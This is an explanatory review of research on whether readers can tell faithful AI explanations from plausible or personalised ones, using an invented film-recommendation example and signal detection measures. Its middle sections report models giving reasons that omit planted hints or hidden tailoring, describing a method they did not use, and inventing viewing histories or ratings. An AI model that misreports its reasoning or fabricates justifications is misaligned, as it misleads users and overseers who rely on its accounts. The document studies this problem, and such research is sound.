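# Whether users can distinguish accurate from merely plausible or personalised AI explanations

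## Accurate, faithful, plausible and personalised explanations

Many AI systems give reasons for their outputs. A streaming service might say why it recommended a film, and a chatbot might explain its answer to a medical question. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict text, can write both the answer and the explanation, and can tailor the explanation to the reader. Researchers have run many experiments on whether readers can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one, with mixed results. Some of the confusion arises because "good explanation" can refer to several properties, and an explanation can have some of them without the others.

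### One film, four explanations

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, worked with a system that recommends films by following links in a knowledge graph, a database that connects viewers, films, actors and genres. One of its paths runs from a viewer to *Interstellar*, which the viewer had watched, then to the label "drama film", and from that label to *Dark Water*. Call the viewer Anna, and treat this path as the whole reason for the recommendation. Here are four invented explanations that could appear under the title:

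- Genre: "You watched *Interstellar*, which we list as a drama. *Dark Water* is a drama too."
- Daughter: "Like *Interstellar*, *Dark Water* is about a parent's bond with a daughter."
- Ratings: "Nine in ten viewers who loved *Interstellar* gave *Dark Water* top marks."
- Just-for-you: "Anna, we chose this one specially for you. We know what you like."

| Explanation | True? | The system's reason? | Likely to convince? | Uses data about Anna? |
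|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Daughter | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ratings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Just-for-you | Almost nothing to check | No | Perhaps | Only her name |

An explanation is *accurate* if its statements are true of what it claims to describe, whether that is the world or the model. The daughter explanation is accurate as a remark about two films. Adding "we recommended this because" to the front makes it inaccurate, since the system never used the theme.

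An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually led the model to its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down further: the stated reasons must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, and the account must not leave out anything critical. That suggests a test. Delete the drama label from the database, and if *Dark Water* drops off Anna's list, the genre explanation has held up. Rewrite the plot so that the daughter is a nephew, and the recommendation stays where it was, so the daughter explanation fails. (Some authors also use "faithful" for text that sticks to the user's input, a different idea that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing with this one.)

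A *plausible* explanation is one that readers find convincing, whether or not it is accurate or faithful. The genre explanation may well be the least plausible of the four, because "drama" is a weak reason to link a space epic to a ghost story.

A *personalised* explanation uses data about a particular reader to fit its content, order or wording to them. A *generic* one, such as "*Dark Water* is a drama about a mother and her daughter", is the same for every reader. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) observe in *PONTE* that most explanation methods are generic. Designers may personalise explanations for types of people or for one individual, and *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) lists some systems that use people's preferences and others that also use their performance. The just-for-you explanation is personalised only because it includes Anna's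 name. It is close to what psychologists call a placebic explanation, which is worded as a reason but gives no useful information.

Whether an explanation fits the user is also separate from whether it is true. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes recommendation explanations that make only true statements about the item but cite features the user does not care for. An explanation can also look personalised when it uses no data about the user. When Wardatzky and colleagues asked an LLM to explain a recommendation without giving it any information about the viewer, it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre, and two other models they tried did the same. Anna could catch an invented history because she knows what she has watched, but she has no way to catch an invented rating figure.

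### Right answers with bad reasons, and the reverse

An explanation can be poor even when the answer is correct. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that was asked for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana, and the sentences that supported its answer. The system gave the right area, but the sentences it selected included an irrelevant one about Ghanzi and left out the one that contained the answer.

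Models often reach correct answers in mathematics through unsound reasoning, or did in 2025. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models correctly answered 117 of 146 olympiad-style problems (80.1%). Human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those correct answers, and behind none of the 13 that were for International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

A model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces an exchange in which a model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. The model correctly answered that it was, since footballers take throw-ins. When the two answer options were reversed, the model switched to "implausible" and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, and midfielders like Silva do not. Someone who knows little about football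 could accept either explanation.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong answer can also come with a perfectly faithful explanation. Faithfulness is useful in such cases. If *Dark Water* is a poor choice for Anna, the genre explanation lets her see how little the system had to go on, while the more attractive daughter explanation hides this.

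### Why faithfulness and plausibility come apart

An explanation's plausibility depends on its text and the reader, while its faithfulness depends on its text and the system it explains. Schuff and colleagues illustrate this by keeping an explanation fixed and replacing the system behind it with one that decides differently. The explanation is as convincing as before but no longer faithful. Replacing the system can also make an explanation faithful. If the recommender behind Anna's screen were replaced with one that does match films by family theme, the daughter explanation would become faithful with no change to its wording.

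Nobody can therefore judge an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to keep faithfulness separate from plausibility. They argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, and that human ratings measure only plausibility.

Plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties, but they can still be correlated in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. However, it tested only a small sample of models and used another LLM to score plausibility. Even if the correlation across models were strong, Anna could not use it to decide which of the lines on her screen to believe.

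### How models come to misreport their reasons

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on what is likely to follow the text so far. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the question and the earlier answer become part of that text, and the model continues it. No step in this process retrieves a record of the computation behind the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that the explanation comes from the same process as the prediction, without information about that process. The model has learned from many examples of how people justify similar answers, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback pushes it further towards reasons that people find coherent. For example, researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for "a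 number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying, as Barez and colleagues recount.

People do something similar. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws the parallel with the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people gave sensible reasons for their preferences that had nothing to do with how they chose.

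Evidence against relying on a model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer, goes back to 2023. That year, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the pattern.

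Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. They planted hints to the answer in exam questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not evidence of a more faithful one. Barez and colleagues, who report the two percentages, add that other researchers think such tests can overstate the problem.

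The figures also vary widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates also depend on the scoring method, with three ways of classifying the same traces giving results that spread over 12.9 percentage points. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This gap may matter more to ordinary readers, because many people read only the answer.

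Planted hints are artificial, but explanations also omit influences without them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a case very close to Anna's. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its trace attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the model picked the show in 30 of 30 runs when it was at the top of the list and in only 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom. Like the daughter explanation, the claim that the show was a big hit is true and plausible but mostly irrelevant to the choice.

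The same thing happens when a model fits its answer to the reader. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues to a user's politics, ethical outlook or expertise and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary stated it outright. So a reader may get an answer slanted towards her views and might find no sign of this even if she read the trace.

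None of this makes self-explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had other AI models make such predictions with and without the explanation and computed

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If predictors go from 80% right to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases the gains ran from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also beat those that a different, sometimes stronger, model wrote for the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves after all. Yet between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor astray. GPT-5.2, for example, declined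 to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it swerved.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on odd behaviour in everyday prompts and found no gain from the explanations of the two models they examined, before any special training. They suspect the results differ because of the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues mostly used tidy tables of facts about subjects such as patients and employees. If they are right, self-explanations do best when the relevant factors are few and already listed, which is not the case for much of what people ask chatbots.

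### Three questions that studies often merge

A single experiment with a single rating scale usually can't establish whether readers notice if an explanation is good, whether personalising it helps, or whether it can raise trust without improving decisions, although it may seem to answer all three questions.

Suppose Anna gives the daughter explanation a rating of five out of five. If she then watches the film, that shows reliance, which is how often people follow the AI's suggestions. If she can say afterwards why the system chose it, that shows comprehension. None of these three measures shows discrimination, which is how well she separates good recommendations from bad ones.

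The study by Wardatzky and colleagues shows that high ratings are not evidence that an explanation is true. They asked 216 people to rate explanations of film recommendations on six five-point scales. Explanations from an LLM that knew nothing about the viewer or the system, and so could not describe either truthfully, averaged 3.63. Those that the LLM wrote from the system's real path averaged 3.12. This difference does not establish that people prefer invented explanations, because the path explanations were also the shortest, at about one sentence, and raters generally gave longer texts higher marks. The participants were also judging recommendations meant for somebody else, which made false claims about the viewer's tastes harder to spot.

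Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people trusted one of two decision aids more and rated it more helpful, but did significantly better with the other. Better decisions also do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

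Personalisation needs to be tested separately, by comparing a personalised explanation with a generic one of similar length for the same recommendation. Otherwise, a benefit attributed to using Anna's viewing history could just as well come from giving a longer explanation or using her name.

How much this matters depends on what the reader can check. Anna risks a wasted evening. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached reasons for the model's real ones. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Herrewijnen and colleagues contrast a doctor, who may spot flawed reasoning in a diagnosis, with a lay reader who finds the technical terms convincing. The doctor can also examine the patient, while the lay reader has only the answer and the reasons given for it. An explanation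 helps lay readers decide when to get a second opinion if they can tell sound reasons from fluent ones. Otherwise, it may make them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than if they had seen no reasons.

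## How experiments test whether people notice explanation quality

To test whether readers can tell sound explanations from merely fluent ones, researchers need explanations whose quality they already know. Some write good and bad versions themselves. Others use questions with known answers and check whether an explanation led people to the correct answer. These designs measure slightly different things, which accounts for some of the disagreement between studies.

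### Changing the explanation

The most direct method is to plant errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people 24 photographs of meals, with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The researchers made the AI go wrong six times, and in one case it misidentified apples and beets as avocados and bacon. After each photograph, the 183 participants in one of the experiments said whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients. They said yes about 80% of the time overall, and about half the time when the examples or ingredients were wrong.

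So people noticed many of the errors and missed many others, but this result applies only to the kinds of errors the researchers planted. Anyone can see from a photograph that an apple is not an avocado, whereas Anna cannot see that "nine in ten viewers" is made up. Wrong explanations also tend to come with wrong answers, so a participant who rejects both may have spotted only the wrong answer. To test explanations and answers separately, Schuff and colleagues built artificial question-answering systems, including one that gave right answers with randomly chosen supporting sentences and another that gave random answers with the right supporting sentences. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes work in which Morrison and colleagues also treat wrong explanations separately from wrong answers.

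A placebic control replaces the explanation with an empty one, such as "we chose this film because it met our criteria". If people accept the AI's answers just as often with the empty version, the content of the real one probably made little difference. The opposite result is harder to interpret. People may do better with a real explanation because they weighed its reasons, or because it contained facts that helped them work out the answer for themselves. Lai and Tan used something close to a placebic control in a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). One group saw the AI's verdict with words in the review highlighted at random, which is not quite an empty explanation because it can draw attention to the wrong words.

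Researchers can also give people faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same model. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this with a biased model. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted it almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. This is good evidence that an unfaithful explanation can do harm, but it doesn't show whether the same people could have identified the truthful explanation if they had seen both. The design also requires researchers to know the model's real reasons, and for an LLM they seldom do.

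A useful control for personalised explanations is an explanation written for somebody else. Anna might see one that the system wrote for another viewer, Ben, in the same format and at the same length. If she likes it as much as the one written for her, she is probably responding to the appearance of personalisation. The control is weak if Ben's tastes resemble hers.

### Asking for a prediction or a verdict

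Researchers can also give people the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues gave to AI observers. Buçinca and colleagues told participants the true fat content of each meal and asked what the AI would decide. Participants were right 64% of the time, but only about 40% when the explanation contained an error.

Asking people to predict the model's decision comes closest of these tests to measuring whether an explanation is faithful, but it is less informative about everyday use because it requires people to study the explanation. Someone who only wants to know whether a meal is fatty can skip the explanation.

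In the design closest to everyday use, participants see an answer with its explanation and judge whether the answer is right. A second group sees only the answers, which is essential because people can also recognise a wrong answer from their own knowledge. However, this design tests only whether people notice wrong answers, so a participant who accepts a right answer with a terrible explanation is still scored as correct.

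### Hits, false alarms and bias

When people accept or reject each answer, the hit rate (H) is the share of correct answers they accept, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of wrong answers they accept. Experiments with exam problems use a measure similar to F called false trust. Neither rate means much alone, since a person who accepts every answer scores 100% on both.

The names come from signal detection theory, which deals with how people pick out a signal from noise. It combines H and F into a measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a measure of response bias, c:

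d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the position. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The same change in percentage changes z more near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

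The formulas assume that each answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and that she accepts the ones above some threshold. They also assume that right and wrong answers each form a bell curve of convincingness, and that the two curves are equally wide. The curves overlap, but right answers seem more convincing on average. The distance between the peaks is d′, and c is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between them. A reader with a d′ of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and one who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2. A negative c means that she accepts answers readily, and a positive c means that she tends to reject them.

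Accepting every right answer causes a problem because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances, and does the same for false alarms. Fifty hits out of 50 then become 50.5 out of 51, or 99%, and z is about 2.3.

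Some experiments ask for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Researchers can then measure a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in the AI's answers and the confidence those answers warrant.

### How accuracy can rise without better discrimination

In a hypothetical experiment, people see 100 AI answers to yes-or-no questions, 50 right and 50 wrong. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer leaves them with the right one. They accept 30 right answers and 25 wrong ones without explanations, and 40 right answers and 35 wrong ones with explanations.

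| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All answers accepted | 55% | 75% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.13 | −0.68 |

Acceptance has risen by 20 points and accuracy has not moved. The ten extra right answers that people accept exactly cancel the ten extra wrong ones. Discrimination has hardly changed either, while c has fallen sharply. The explanations have made people readier to say yes. (The small rise in d′ comes from the way z stretches the scale, as H is 10 points above F in both columns. If one person had judged all 100 answers, the standard error of each d′ would be roughly 0.25, far too large for the difference to mean anything.)

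Now suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and people behave exactly as before. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right,

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

Without explanations, people accept 48 of the 80 right answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so their accuracy is 58%. With explanations, they accept 64 of the right answers and reject 6 of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 70%. H, F and d′ are the same as in the table, so this 12-point rise doesn't prove that explanations help people judge answers, though it would look like proof if a study reported nothing else.

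Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a formula that shows where the 12 points come from. If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones and accept a share A of them, their expected accuracy is

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

This rises with A whenever the AI is right more than half the time. In the example, acceptance rises from 58% to 78%. At those rates, people who chose at random which answers to accept would go from 54.8% to 66.8% accuracy, also a gain of 12 points, so the extra acceptance accounts for the whole improvement. People who accepted every answer without reading it would be even more accurate, at 80%.

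The improvement is still useful when wrong answers do little harm, because it then makes sense to follow a reliable AI more often. But people in the example also accept 14 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 10, and in medicine the harm from those four could outweigh the benefit of accepting 16 more right ones. An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers avoids this problem, though participants then work with an AI that is right only half the time.

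*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result similar to the invented example. In two comparisons, explanations raised a combined score for following right advice and overriding wrong advice by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But in one analysis, people correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, which was not a significant difference. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against treating the higher score as evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

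Berger and colleagues applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. They counted only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of these cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ (discrimination) of about 0.43 and a c (bias) of about +0.63, so people discriminated weakly and mostly kept their own answer. In 16 further conditions, most of them with explanations, the researchers found no clear pattern of change in either measure. Some of these figures are estimates, because in three of the original studies different people answered with and without the AI, so nobody could observe who had changed their mind.

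The value of c is positive in these data but negative in the invented example, partly because the two count different cases. The invented example includes every answer, and people naturally accept an answer they would have given anyway. Values of d′ and c from two studies are comparable only if both studies count the same kinds of cases.

### Separating reliance from agreement

If someone already thinks a hotel review is fake and the AI agrees, her final answer is no evidence that she relied on the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They counted only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed, developing a two-part approach that they had proposed in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). Their two measures are:

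relative AI reliance = (times people switched to the AI's right answer) / (times they were wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (times people kept their own right answer) / (times they were right at first and the AI was wrong)

AI reliance and self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never changes her mind scores the reverse. To score highly on both, a person has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

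In the experiment, 200 people each sorted 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The AI was usually 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced each verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, which was not a significant difference. Schemmer and colleagues argue that highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would also have lowered self-reliance significantly.

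In signal detection terms, relative AI reliance in these cases is H and relative self-reliance is 1 − F. The group averages give a d′ of about 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it, so highlighting may have helped a little, from a starting point close to zero. The 71.9% mostly reflects people's habit of keeping their first answer, which they also did about 70% of the time when the AI was right. The researchers had taken the figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

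The procedure itself may encourage that habit. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people can become anchored to a first answer, and that outside the laboratory they often see the AI's advice before forming a view. But if participants don't give a first answer, researchers can't tell in any single case whether they relied on the AI or already agreed with it.

The choice of measure also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a person and the AI are both wrong about a review, and the person keeps the wrong answer. According to Raees and Papangelis, the older scoring method counts this as over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis surveyed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and 10 relative AI reliance. Studies that used different measures could reach opposite conclusions about explanations even if their participants behaved identically.

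A low score may also reflect the task more than the reader. If an AI's errors follow no pattern and leave no trace in the explanation, nobody could catch them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this by comparing people's results with the best performance anyone could achieve by combining the human's own predictions with the AI's recommendations.

### Why ratings mislead

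Asking people how far they trust an explanation or how well they understand it is much quicker, but it can go wrong. Buçinca and colleagues showed this early on, in the experiment with two decision aids that Schuff and colleagues cite. In a second version of the meal experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and decided for themselves whether the meal was fatty. Sixty-five of them saw two kinds of explanation, one listing the ingredients the AI had recognised and the other showing four meals it classed as similar.

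Participants trusted the ingredient lists more than the similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5). When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both (81% and 78% correct). When it was wrong, they were correct only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, against 63% with the similar meals. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, was therefore about 0.83 with the explanations they trusted more and 1.10 with the others.

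The prediction task would not have revealed this, because people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either kind of explanation and trusted the similar meals more. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference between the tasks. People who had to work through the explanations preferred the easier kind, while people who could ignore them may have taken the more demanding list of ingredients as a sign of competence. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay attention, eight preferred the similar meals.

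This study was small, covered one topic and used a simulated AI, although the researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. Ratings did match performance when the researchers compared having explanations with having none. People trusted the AI more with explanations and also made better decisions (74% correct against 68%). But ratings were a poor guide for choosing between two kinds of explanation, which is what designers often use them for.

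Ratings can also stay the same when behaviour changes. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, even though people with highlighting switched to correct advice more often. Even ratings of reliance itself are only a rough guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other.

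Some recent studies still collect only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people charts of how various models had made predictions, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack. Participants saw each chart once by itself and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the prediction by 0.26. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and a smaller study with an older LLM gave similar results.

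The effect on ratings looks solid, but the researchers did not check whether participants understood the charts. Almost all of the rise in trust accompanied the rise in perceived understanding. They acknowledge that this would happen whether people had learned something or a logical-sounding text had given them an illusion of understanding. The text for a circuit-board inspection system also mentioned that, in an earlier study, heatmaps like the one on screen had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That figure could raise trust by itself, and people who saw only the chart did not get it. This scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance. A simple addition would be to give some participants a text that gives a wrong interpretation of the chart and see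 whether their ratings go down.

### A design for the whole question

To show whether personalised explanations help people judge an AI, an experiment would pair half of the AI's answers with personalised explanations and half with generic ones, with the same mix of right and wrong answers in each half. Participants would accept or reject each answer. The researchers would then calculate d′ (how well participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones) and c (their overall tendency to accept or reject answers) separately for the personalised and generic explanations.

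Suppose that with generic explanations people accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Here are two invented results for the personalised versions:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Personalised, and more informative | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Personalised, and only more persuasive | 80% | 53% | 0.77 | −0.46 |

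An experiment that used only right answers would show the same benefit in both cases, because acceptance rises from 70% to 80% in each. Trust ratings might well rise in both too. Experiments need wrong answers to distinguish an explanation that informs people from one that merely persuades them.

To learn whether people notice bad reasons as well as bad answers, the researchers would also have to vary the quality of the explanation. They would pair some right answers with unsound reasons, and some wrong answers with reasons that are accurate but incomplete. Participants would judge the answer and the reasons separately, and the researchers would calculate d′ and c for each. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also separates conclusions from reasons, using AI advisers whose decisions and reasoning match a person's values to different degrees. But it deals with personal and moral advice, which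 may have no single correct answer, so it can't measure discrimination in this sense.

The personalised and generic versions would need to match in length and amount of evidence. A third version, written for another participant, would show whether any benefit came from a real fit with the reader. The researchers would also need a group that saw no explanations, and enough wrong answers to estimate F properly. Including wrong answers is awkward because their personalised explanations have to fit the reader as well as those for right answers. If they are clumsier, participants may spot them by their style.

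Film recommendations add a further difficulty because researchers have no answer key for whether *Dark Water* is right for Anna. They can ask her to rate how much she expects to enjoy it, have her rate it again after watching, and compare the two ratings.

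## Film recommendations explained for one viewer or for anyone

Comparing a viewer's ratings before and after watching a film takes an evening per recommendation, so researchers often ask viewers to rate an explanation as soon as they have read it. Three studies did this with personalised and generic explanations of film recommendations. Personalised explanations had little or no overall advantage in the two smaller studies, but in the largest, people who saw them gave higher ratings and were more willing to watch the films.

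### Three favourites and three dislikes

Silva, Marinho and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems*, asked 94 people to name three films they liked and three they disliked. GPT-3.5 Turbo, accessed through OpenAI's API, then picked two films for each person to watch and two to avoid. The researchers added two recommendations per person, drawn at random from 594 popular films, for a total of 564 films, including 188 to avoid.

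The model wrote half of the explanations using the person's likes and dislikes, and half with no information about the person. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how well each explanation matched their taste in films (personalisation), how much it helped them judge how much they would like the film (effectiveness) and how convincing it was (persuasiveness).

People expected to enjoy the model's picks about half a point more than the random films, so the model had learned something about their tastes from six titles. But its personalised explanations for those picks did no better than the generic ones on any of the three ratings. The estimates for effectiveness and persuasiveness slightly favoured the generic explanations, by 0.10 and 0.27 points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

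The personalised and generic explanations were easy to tell apart. For his master's dissertation, *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable Recommender Systems*, Silva (2025) had GPT-4o sort their sentences by type of argument. About 32% of the sentences in the personalised explanations contained an argument from similarity or comparison, such as that a film had a similar tone to *Saw*, one of the person's favourites. About 3% of the sentences in the generic explanations did, and most simply praised or criticised the film. Silva had no labelled examples to check GPT-4o's sorting against, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

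Silva and his colleagues suggest that the ratings did not differ because people's tastes influenced the generic explanations through the choice of film. If a system picks *Dark Water* because Anna likes family dramas, even a plain description of it will mention a mother and daughter, and Anna may well say that this resonates with her. Participants also rated how well an explanation fit their tastes, not whether it was written for them. Anna could see at once that only one of two explanations mentions *Interstellar* and still give both four out of five.

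The ratings therefore can't show whether readers recognise a personalised explanation. They suggest that when the film already suits the reader, mentioning her favourites does little to improve her opinion of the explanation. Even that is uncertain, because a study of 94 people can miss a small effect.

### Random and unfamiliar films

The random films had not been matched to any viewer, so their generic descriptions carried no information about a viewer's tastes. For these films, personalised explanations scored higher for personalisation than generic ones. Random films scored 0.80 points below the model's own picks on this rating when the explanations were generic, but the estimates imply a gap of only about 0.31 when they were personalised.

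This fits the leakage theory, but it is also concerning because personalising the text made arbitrary recommendations look more like chosen ones. When the system picks a film at random, a text that connects it to someone's favourites leaves out how it was chosen. The connection may still be real, like the shared theme in the daughter explanation of *Dark Water*.

The results also depended on whether participants knew the film. They did not know 25% of the model's picks and 49% of the random films. Generic explanations were 0.41 points less effective for unfamiliar films than for familiar ones, while personalised explanations were about equally effective for both. Personalised explanations were 0.28 points less convincing than generic ones for familiar films but about 0.22 points more convincing for unfamiliar films, probably because people who know a film already have their own opinion of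 it.

These exceptions are weaker evidence than they look. The results for unfamiliar films were significant only at the usual 5% level, and with more than a dozen comparisons, one or two could reach that level by chance. Silva and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhou and Joachims that found the opposite pattern, with ChatGPT's reviews doing better than human ones only for films that people had seen, though the two studies are not directly comparable. For films to avoid, generic explanations scored about a third of a point higher than personalised ones on both how effective and how convincing they were. Silva and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT was reluctant to criticise.

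The abstract's only finding about personalised explanations is that they were more effective for unfamiliar films. The broader result, that they generally did no better than generic ones, appears in the introduction and conclusion. Later papers differ in which result they cite. *Towards Personality-Aware Explanations for Music Recommendations Using Generative AI* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2025) reports that personalising the explanations had no measurable effect. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) instead mentions improvements for less relevant recommendations. Readers of only the second summary would probably not guess that the main comparison found no difference.

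### An earlier result with two readings

The study by Silva and colleagues followed a surprising result in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020). Balog and Radlinski asked 702 crowd workers to read about strangers' tastes, recommend films as if to a friend about to board a plane, and explain each choice. Each explanation had one of seven goals, such as persuading the friend or showing the worker's reasoning. Other workers voted for the best explanations, and the strangers rated the winners. For comparison, the strangers also rated a generic text, the synopsis a search engine displays for a film.

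The synopsis did about as well as the best personalised explanations. When people judged one film at a time, it scored 3.16 out of 4 for helping them determine how much they would like the film. The seven kinds of personalised explanation averaged between 2.64 and 3.12.

Silva and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers may have lacked the skill to tailor their explanations, or that readers may have been unable to tell the difference. Balog and Radlinski reject the idea that the workers were simply poor writers, because some of their explanations were as good as the synopsis and the vote had already removed the weaker ones.

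There is also some evidence against the second reading. The synopsis scored only 2.76 for helping people understand the basis of the recommendation, while the best personalised explanations scored 3.37. Readers apparently noticed that a plot summary gave no reason for choosing the film for them. (When people judged three films at once, the scores were 3.00 and 3.20, which was not a significant difference.)

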